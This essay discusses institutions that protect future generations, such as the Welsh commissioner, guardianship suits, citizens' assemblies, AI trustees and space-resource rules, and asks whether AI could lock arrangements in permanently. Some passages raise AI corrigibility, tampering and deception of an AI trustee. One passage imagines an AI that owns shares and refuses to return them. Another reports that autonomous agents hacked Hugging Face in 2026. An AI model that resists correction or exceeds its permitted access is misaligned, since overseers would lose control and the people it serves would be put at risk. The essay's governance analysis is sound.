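The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Under section 20, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can investigate a public body and make recommendations. The body must publish a response, and it can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

The Act's best-known success came in 2019, when the Welsh government dropped plans for a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued that the road was incompatible with the Act and that public transport would do more for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. The first minister later said the Act had been instrumental in the decision. The road was expensive and unpopular, so the government might have dropped it anyway, but the Act at least gave opponents inside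 the government an official reason to object.

The Welsh parliament's latest review, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026), found that progress had been slow and mixed and that few members of the public knew about the Act. Howe used the section 20 review power twice and said that threatening a review had sometimes been enough. Her successor, Derek Walker, had not used it.

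Money is part of the problem. Howe's office paid for reviews from its reserves, but a change in accounting rules stopped Walker from keeping reserves. His budget also comes from the Welsh government, which he is supposed to hold to account. The committee wants parliament to appoint and fund the commissioner, and asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. The minister then in charge saw no need for stronger enforcement and called the lack of enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice".

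*Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), published by the commissioner's own office, Future Generations Cymru, reports that 86 percent of stakeholders surveyed had a positive impression of the office. Most stakeholders already work with the office, so the public could still know little about it. The report also includes AI among the commissioner's areas of work.

The UN declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, is weaker still. Governments promised to take future generations into account, but no representative of future people can sue a government that breaks the promise. The declaration may nonetheless help campaigners. One county in California has endorsed it and plans to appoint a local representative, according to Averchenkova and colleagues.

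### Guardians and public trusts

Courts can protect future people without a special office if someone can bring a case for them. Guardianship lets one person act legally for others who cannot act for themselves, such as small children. Courts already appoint guardians for unborn beneficiaries of private trusts, and some campaigners want them to appoint guardians for future people in disputes over public policy.

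A guardian for future people could defend the resources covered by the public trust doctrine. Under this doctrine, the state holds certain natural resources for present and future citizens and cannot dispose of them as an ordinary owner could. In 1869, Illinois gave a railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan at Chicago, but it took the land back four years later. The US Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 1892 because a legislature could not permanently surrender control of a harbor it held for the public.

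Advocates for future people won a much broader case in Colombia in 2018. A group of 25 children and young adults had sued over the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. Colombia's Supreme Court held that the government had duties to people not yet born and that the Colombian Amazon had rights of its own. It gave the government four months to plan how to stop deforestation. The plaintiffs later complained that the government had not properly carried out the order.

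A similar case failed in the United States. In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in 2015, a group of 21 young people asked the court to order the government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuel emissions. They relied partly on the public trust doctrine, and the climate scientist James Hansen took part as guardian for future generations. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs, but ruled two to one that judges had no power to order and supervise such a plan.

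The Illinois dispute was about a single grant of land, whereas the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted judges to oversee national energy policy for years. A court can block or delay one act much more easily than it can supervise a policy, so a guardian who challenged one irreversible decision about AI would have a better chance on this point. But courts have mainly applied the public trust doctrine to water, shores and other natural resources, and they would have to extend it a long way to cover software.

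### Two experiments on taking from later generations

Laboratory games can test whether institutions change how people treat those who come after them. In the 2014 paper *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five people a shared pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow.

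When people decided individually how much to take, 68 percent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group, only four were still full, and none lasted to the fourth group. Usually, a few people who took more than their share had depleted the pool for everyone who came later.

In another 20 games, each of the five people voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median vote. In all 20, the pool survived until the game ended.

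Arithmetic explains most of the difference. If each person has a 68 percent chance of choosing a fair share, all five will do so only about 15 percent of the time, but at least three will do so about 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the proportion of people choosing a fair share to 88 percent, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take more. At that rate, the chance of a fair majority is about 99 percent.

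Far fewer pools survived when two of the five people could ignore the vote. In simulations based on people's actual choices, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with only 1.5 percent when two people could ignore it. A national law on AI may similarly achieve little if developers in other countries can ignore it.

Voting helped because most participants already cared about the next group. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when someone speaks for later groups. Japanese students in groups of three had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. For the first group in each chain of groups, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged.

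In some chains, one of the three students had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although their own pay still depended on the present group's choice. Groups with such a representative chose B 60 percent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) for groups without one. The representatives also seem to have persuaded others, since about 54 percent of the other students in their groups ended up favoring B, compared with 28 percent of students in groups without a representative.

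The representative made the most difference in groups with at least one student whom a questionnaire did not class as generous. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, compared with none of the nine without one. When all three students were classed as generous, the representative made no clear difference.

The 60 groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because they belonged to only 12 chains and each group could see what earlier ones had chosen. Among the first groups, which had nobody to copy, five of seven with a representative chose B, compared with one of five without. That fits the overall result, but the numbers are tiny. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The students could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, while people making decisions today can't meet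 the people of 2126.

The experiment nevertheless suggests a simple reform. A cabinet or parliamentary committee could assign one of its members, who would need no new legal powers, to argue for future people whenever it discusses a decision it cannot reverse.

### Longtermist institutional reform

Longtermists believe that improving the far future is an especially important moral goal because so many people may live in it. John and MacAskill propose four reforms that would make governments give more attention to those people.

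One proposal is for governments to set up independent research institutes that study long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. It would also create permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Ireland's citizens' assembly is a partial precedent, since its advice led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

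Another reform is the posterity impact statement, which would work like the environmental reports that many governments require for large projects. Anyone proposing a law with significant long-term effects would have to publish an assessment of those effects. The rules could also make legislators pay an insurance premium against the expected damage. For a law about AI, though, it might be impossible to estimate the damage within a factor of a thousand.

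Their most ambitious idea is an upper house of parliament that serves only future generations. Laws would need the consent of both houses. Citizens chosen by lot would fill the upper house, perhaps alongside randomly selected experts, and members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. Later members might set those pensions, knowing that their own successors would judge them.

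John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative. Giving each house a veto protects existing law. If dangerous AI development is legal, the upper house can't restrict it without the lower house's consent. The pensions also give members only a weak incentive to consider the distant future. Someone who serves in 2035 might receive a pension based on results in 2065, and reaching 2126 would take at least two more rounds of judgment. Each round might reward loyalty to the house's current opinions more than good foresight.

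### Guessing what future people want, without their votes

Nobody can know what people in 2126 will want, and they will surely disagree with one another. Averchenkova and colleagues reply that they will at least need clean air, food and water, and will probably value security and self-determination. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle most political questions. For example, Howe might have been wrong about whether later generations would prefer public transport to a motorway.

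The objection that a guardian can't know what future people will want is much weaker when one option leaves them free to choose and another does not. The guardian's ignorance is then a good reason to leave the choice to them. A large benefit or an urgent danger can still outweigh that reason, but weighing it requires much less guesswork than designing a transport system for 2126.

It is also undemocratic for an appointee to overrule elected representatives, as members of the Knesset complained. Defenders of guardians can reply that future people are affected by laws but already cannot vote, and that many democracies let unelected judges strike down laws. But judges apply a written constitution, while a guardian with a broad mandate could present ordinary political opinions as the wishes of the unborn. It would help to involve the public, as Wales did by holding a national conversation before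 it passed its Act. Citizens' assemblies could also review a guardian's work.

The problem grows with the guardian's power. A guardian who can only give advice takes no power from voters, and one who can only delay a policy briefly takes very little. A permanent veto could let one unelected person block a policy that most people have supported for years. Future people would be no more able to remove a bad guardian than a bad government.

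### Six months before an irreversible release

Suppose that in 2029 a government has trained a powerful AI model with public money and wants to publish it for anyone to download. Schools, hospitals and small companies would benefit, but once people have copied the model, the government can't take it back. By law, an office for future people may delay such a decision once, for up to six months. The office can use that time to test the model and publish its findings. The government must respond to the findings, and parliament then decides.

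The delay is worth its cost if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the release would cause a disaster, and L is the size of the loss. The chance that the delay would reveal the danger and persuade parliament to stop the release is q, and C is the cost of waiting. Suppose waiting costs $10 billion in lost benefits, and there is a 2 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster. If q is 20 percent, the delay prevents an expected loss of $20 billion and is worthwhile. If q is 5 percent, it prevents only $5 billion and is not. (This ignores the risk that the tests wrongly persuade parliament to cancel a harmless release.)

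A delay without good tests is therefore mostly wasted. The Welsh commissioner's budget peaked at £1.8 million a year, which would cover little of the cost of examining a leading AI model. The office would need its own computing power and technical staff, and full access to the model. Some staff would also need security clearance, or ministers could keep the most dangerous decisions secret, as Israel's law allowed.

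*Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on designing AI governance institutions, suggests a mandate that outlasts election cycles, citing future generations commissioners. Without such a mandate, a government with a simple majority could abolish the office in a week to avoid waiting six months. A constitution could provide that any law weakening the office takes effect only after the next election.

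The office should also be able to ask a court to enforce the delay. The judges would only check whether the law covered the decision and whether the government had waited, so they would avoid the difficulty in *Juliana*. To limit disputes, the law could list the decisions it covers, such as publishing a model above a certain level of capability or giving an AI system control of weapons with no human override.

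Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Six months may be far too long if criminals are about to use a rival model to attack hospitals and the government's model would help the hospitals defend themselves. Parliament could have the power to end a delay early by a two-thirds vote. In most countries, the government would need some support from its opponents, who would have less reason than ministers to exaggerate the emergency.

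The delay would leave everyone else free to release a similar model, as a veto inside one company would. The office would also struggle with gradual changes. If ministries hand their work to AI systems one task at a time and let go of the staff who know how to do it, no single step may look irreversible, so the office might never have a clear occasion to use its power.

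## When AI could make an arrangement permanent

If ministries hand their work to AI systems, the rules those systems follow could become much harder to change. Officials retire, judges read old laws in new ways, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that took over these jobs might follow the same instructions for as long as someone kept the machines running. A founder could use such systems to keep a promise to people in 2126 that human trustees would probably break. But the same systems could leave those people with a bad rule that nobody can repeal.

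### Why institutions have not lasted

Founders die, and their successors have their own opinions. Even loyal successors have to apply old instructions to situations the founder never imagined, which is how Franklin's loans to craftsmen became home mortgages in Philadelphia. When people find an institution intolerable, they can rebel or stop obeying it.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, that AI could remove all of these causes of change. Rulers might live much longer thanks to new medicine, or leave behind AI systems that think as they did. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. If most members of the next generation were AI systems, whoever built them could choose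 their values.

Courts could settle arguments about what a rule means by starting up the AI that first learned it, which MacAskill compares to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Rebels would have little chance against machines that did the work of soldiers and police. A regime that designed its own citizens could also design them to approve of it, so there might be no rebels.

Trammell and Patel add that a more stable world might lack the shocks that have broken up old fortunes, so patient investors could keep increasing their share of wealth.

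### The argument that lock-in is possible

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in once its long-run future has become much less uncertain. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and a country's form of government could be locked in while its leaders and taxes kept changing.

They argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The argument has four main premises:

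1. Computers can preserve a detailed description of someone's goals without losing anything.
2. Developers can build AI systems that understand those goals and pursue them reliably.
3. These systems can do all of an institution's work, including enforcing its rules, so it no longer depends on people's loyalty.
4. If the institution is powerful enough, no rival or disaster will destroy it.

The premise about storage is the easiest to defend. Suppose ten data centers hold copies of the goals, each has a 1 percent chance of burning down in any year, and the survivors replace lost copies. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in 100 billion billion. A war could destroy all ten at once, but the institution could keep more copies in more places.

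However, people can preserve a text perfectly and still disagree about its meaning, so MacAskill suggests also keeping the original AI to check whether later versions still have the same goals. But an AI from 2030 would know nothing about the world of 2230 until someone described it, and that person could slant the description.

The second premise assumes that developers can solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They have not solved it yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* mentions that autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. But imperfect alignment would not necessarily prevent lock-in. An AI that slightly misunderstood its founder's goals could defend its mistaken version of them for as long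 as it would have defended the real ones.

The third premise requires capable robots as well as software. Until robots can run power stations and chip factories, people could bring down an AI-run institution by refusing to work for it.

The most obvious objection to the last premise is that competition between countries has ended many regimes. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance could become dominant soon after AGI arrives, because even a small lead in AI might grow into an overwhelming one. If none did, two rivals could still sign a permanent treaty, provided each could check that the other's military AI was built to obey it. A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that distant star systems could not stay in close enough contact to keep the same culture. This is a good reason to doubt that one culture could control a galaxy,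 but not that one could control Earth in 2126.

Outside shocks also threaten the arrangement. MacAskill expects them to become rarer as forecasting improves and society runs out of major inventions to make. But society would first have to get through a rush of new inventions, any of which might overturn the arrangement. He replies that rulers who secure their power briefly can use that time to secure it for longer, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

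Suppose a world government has a 95 percent chance of lasting 10 years, then uses that time to secure a 95 percent chance of lasting another 20 years, then another 40, with each period twice as long as the last. It has about a 60 percent chance of lasting through ten such periods, or more than 10,000 years. If the risk of failure also halves with each period, the government has about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. An institution with a steady risk of 0.5 percent a year has the same chance of lasting the first 10 years, but practically no chance of lasting 10,000.

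Permanence therefore depends on whether rulers could keep reducing the risk, and no historical case can settle that. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* called its own case for stable AI societies "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is more confident, though his estimate is a personal judgment. He expects the variance in the long-term future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. But a fund for people in 2126 needs only a century of stability, so AI could make it much safer even if million-year institutions are impossible.

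### What an AI trustee would need

An AI trustee is an AI system charged with carrying out a founder's instructions. It could manage the whole fund or only check what human trustees do.

An AI trustee would first have to understand the founder's purpose. Suppose the deed for the $83 billion fund says to protect people in 2126 from disasters, and by then machines have put almost everyone out of work. The trustee would have to decide whether this is a disaster. If the founder had recorded hundreds of hours of interviews, the AI might predict the founder's answer better than the judge in the Buck case could guess what Beryl Buck wanted. But once the founder was dead, nobody could check the prediction. Even rules that seem clear can be hard to define. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario for managing advanced AI, the scenario's plan for governing space relies partly on future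 AI to work out exactly what counts as torture.

The founder could give the AI a way of reasoning about right and wrong instead of a list of conclusions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a somewhat mistaken method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while somewhat mistaken values would be more likely to persist. The risk for the founder is that the AI's reasoning could lead it to abandon the original purpose, which would be value drift even if the new purpose were better.

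The AI trustee would also have to resist tampering and deception. Comparing it with stored copies would show whether anyone had altered it, but a thief might deceive it instead. For example, a manager who wanted to sell the fund's shares in a company cheaply to a friend could show the AI forged evidence that the company was failing. If every copy of the AI were identical, a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all.

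Rare mistakes also add up. An AI trustee that made 1,000 important decisions a year would make 100,000 in a century. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the fund, the fund would have about a 10 percent chance of ruin over the century. If the chance were one in 10,000 per decision, ruin would be almost certain.

Today an AI system can't own property or sue, so a person or company would have to be the legal trustee. A trust company could hold the shares and promise to follow the AI's advice, but its directors would still answer to a court. MacAskill expects AI agents to gain some of the rights that companies have as legal persons because of economic pressure, but he warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make them harder to control. An AI that owned the shares outright could refuse to return them even if its judgment had clearly failed, so for now it seems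 safer to leave ownership with people.

Finally, the AI trustee has to be what AI researchers call corrigible, meaning that it lets people change or stop it. But whoever can correct the trustee can also redirect the money. The company that built the AI would know best how to repair it, but would be a poor choice if the fund owned its shares. A court could approve each correction, and independent engineers could check what had changed.

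### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on November 25, 2026, that people at Anthropic commonly believe humans will and should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Three days earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future.

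Dario Amodei replied the same day that he opposes government by AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions than democracies, and that this applies "word for word" to AI. He treats automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) adds that the original Axios story cited an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, though this could fit his distinction if he meant particular tasks.

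An AI trustee's work would fall on both sides of Amodei's line. Choosing investments is a task, but deciding whether to feed people during a famine in 2070 or keep the money for 2126 is much closer to governing. Voting the fund's shares could be either, depending on whether the vote is about an auditor or the release of a dangerous model. The comparison with autocracy is weaker for a trust than for a state, because beneficiaries don't normally elect human trustees either. But human trustees eventually die or retire, while an AI trustee might stay in place indefinitely.

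CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei has also cautioned against relying too heavily on AI to do safety research, because the systems may not be trustworthy. He said Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without human supervision. If developers can't yet trust an AI with that, it would be reckless to give one unsupervised control of a fund for a century. An AI that monitored human trustees and reported suspicious payments would be much less risky, because it could not move any money itself.

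### Too easy or too hard to change

Living people can take what an institution holds for later generations if its rules are easy to change, as Alberta's government did with its oil fund's income. But if nobody can change the rules, a mistake may last forever. The Hershey school's 1909 deed limited admission to white boys, and an incorruptible AI trustee with no power to revise the deed would still be enforcing that rule.

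Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* deals with the same dilemma on a larger scale. It proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star carry an AI "nightwatchman" to enforce a short list of rules there. A list that is too long and too hard to update could block moral progress, but dangerous people will find a way around one that is too short or change one that is too easy to update.

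Several remedies offer partial protection:

- **Delayed amendment.** A change takes effect only after, say, 20 years, so the people who vote for it have less to gain from a raid. But it also takes 20 years to correct a mistake or respond to an emergency.
- **Sunsets.** A rule expires unless people renew it. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, an international satellite project that began under temporary agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. For a fund, the deed must also say who gets the assets if the rules lapse, or everyone will simply wait for that date. A sunset can depend on events, as with the Anthropic founders' special share, which disappears when too few founders remain. MacAskill suggests that it could also depend on how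 much computing has taken place, since AI might do decades' worth of thinking in a year.
- **Staged release.** The fund could unlock a fifth of its shares every 20 years until 2126. If people in 2046 wasted their part, the other four fifths would remain, and the trustees could correct mistakes before the next release. But those same people might try to break the lock on the rest.
- **Supermajorities and rival trustees.** Several independent trustees, human or AI, could hold the fund together, with most of them having to approve any change.

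The table shows the tradeoff for five trustees if each independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming corrupt and a 70 percent chance of recognizing a rule that needs changing.

| Votes needed to change a rule | Chance that corrupt trustees control enough votes | Chance that trustees agree to a necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 860 | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | About 1 in 33,000 | 53% |
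| 5 of 5 | About 1 in 3.2 million | 17% |

Requiring four votes gives far more protection than requiring three, but the trustees would then fail to make almost half of the necessary changes. A fund could set different thresholds for different rules, such as three votes to change what it spends money on and all five to take money reserved for a later generation.

This protection depends on the trustees being independent. If they are five copies of one AI model, they would share any hidden flaw, so there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are corrupt, whatever the threshold. Trustees from rival developers in different countries would be safer. With nightwatchmen, however, variety adds risk, because any one of them might allow a disaster that destroys everything, and each extra design is another chance for a fatal flaw. Rival designs therefore work well only where one bad trustee can't act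 alone.

### Keeping good futures reachable

MacAskill's recent work tries to avoid choosing the final rules now. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses its title to mean a society that is on track for an excellent future but has not decided what that future should be. He compares it to lost travelers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route. He rejects plans for a perfect society because people have repeatedly been sure of such plans and turned out to be wrong. But he also thinks solving one urgent problem at a time is not enough, because superintelligence could bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to choose between them.

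He suggests that such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe, leave many futures open and help people reflect on their values. To achieve this, he recommends preventing dictatorship, giving major new laws an expiry date, delaying claims on space and slowing AI development at its fastest stage. These measures would probably matter more to people in 2126 than any fund, because they protect their right to decide as well as their wealth.

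Viatopia grew out of an earlier idea, the long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what to do with the future. Critics object that humanity can't become safe without making some of the decisions it hopes to postpone. EA Forum's *Long reflection* gives decisions about space settlement and global government as examples. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that people could keep up a long reflection for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment, and suggests that moral thinking may need real situations to work on.

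*For A Deep Reflection* replies that nobody has to freeze progress for 1,000 years, because AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Stefan Torges of Forethought argued in November 2026 that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If people need to live with new ideas before they can judge them, AI can shorten the reflection only to a limited extent.

The critics are right that safety requires some lasting decisions. A ban on settling space, for example, needs an enforcer strong enough to stop anyone who breaks it, and that enforcer might refuse to give up its power. MacAskill's list has the same tension, since he wants to keep options open but also wants a society too stable for anyone to overturn easily. But some decisions are much easier to undo than others. A ten-year ban with inspectors from several countries leaves later generations far more freedom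 than a permanent division of space.

It is also unclear whether anyone would agree to wait. One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that the public will want to slow down before companies make irreversible changes. MacAskill is more hopeful, because political leaders have a lot to lose if their economies start doubling every six months. That risk could persuade them to delay, but also to lock in their own power.

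### Resources that nobody owns yet

Unclaimed resources should be the easiest to save for future people, because nobody has to give up anything they own. The largest are in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and in theory machines orbiting it could capture much of that. A country or company that did so first might outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that this could begin in 10 to 35 years.

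The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban also stops private companies from owning what they extract. A 2015 American law lets US companies keep resources they obtain in space. MacAskill thinks the likely result is "seizers keepers", in which whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely.

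Two treaties follow a different idea, the common heritage principle. Under this principle, no country may claim certain resources, an international body should manage them, and everyone should share the benefits. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the deep seabed outside national waters. Under the treaty's original system, a company that wants to mine must propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then reserves one half for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise.

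The Moon Agreement of 1979 also uses the principle, and requires "due regard" for the interests of present and future generations. Its members must set up a system for sharing the Moon's resources once mining is about to become feasible. But neither this agreement nor the seabed treaty can bind a powerful country that stays out. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the Moon Agreement, and none of them has launched its own astronauts. The seabed treaty has far more members, but the United States isn't one of them, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

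| Rule | Who gains most | Main danger | What people born later receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | Whoever has the best rockets and AI | A race, followed by permanent dominance | Whatever the owners choose to give or sell |
| Equal shares now | Everyone alive today | Poor people sell early and cheaply | Whatever their families have kept |
| Reserve for later people | People born after the first shares go out | Someone seizes the reserve | A share of their own |

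The best argument for letting whoever reaches an asteroid first claim it is that nobody will pay to get there without some right to profit. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), a White House study, estimated that stronger property rights and other policies might double private investment in space within eight years. But investors don't need to own an asteroid forever. If an asteroid pays the same income every year and investors discount future money at 7 percent a year, a 50-year lease is worth about 97 percent as much as permanent ownership. When the lease ends, the asteroid could return to public ownership for the next generation.

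Dividing the Sun's output equally among everyone alive now would be fairer, and each person would have more than 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. But a child born the next day would have no share. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* adds that people who could sell their shares might soon lose them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, but many sold them cheaply and a few people ended up in control of the companies. The essay therefore proposes banning all sales, including through long leases.

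It also suggests dividing up only the resources within 1,000 light-years for now and leaving those farther away to later generations. AI 2040 considers a similar plan, which would give people 10 percent of space resources now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. With 10 percent of the Sun's output, each person alive today would have over 200 times the power that all of humanity now uses. Waiting a century would waste very little, since that is one fifty-millionth of the about 5 billion years the Sun should keep shining.

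Some people would not accept the smaller share. The essay argues that people who can live as long as their energy lasts might see each extra galaxy as extra years of life, not a luxury. Its readers also warn that if later releases go to everyone alive at the time, people could copy themselves to collect more. Counting all of a person's copies as one claimant would help, but it would be hard to decide when a copy had become a different person.

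Like Ben Thompson, *On owning galaxies* questions whether today's property rights will survive advanced AI. If they don't, a reserve will last only as long as someone is willing and able to defend it. Forethought's nightwatchmen could defend one in distant star systems, where help might take thousands of years to arrive. But Forethought's researchers say they would probably oppose them without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Nobody can give such guarantees today. On the Moon and the nearer asteroids, human inspectors could check who was mining what, so countries could try leases and a reserve there without giving an AI the power to enforce them.
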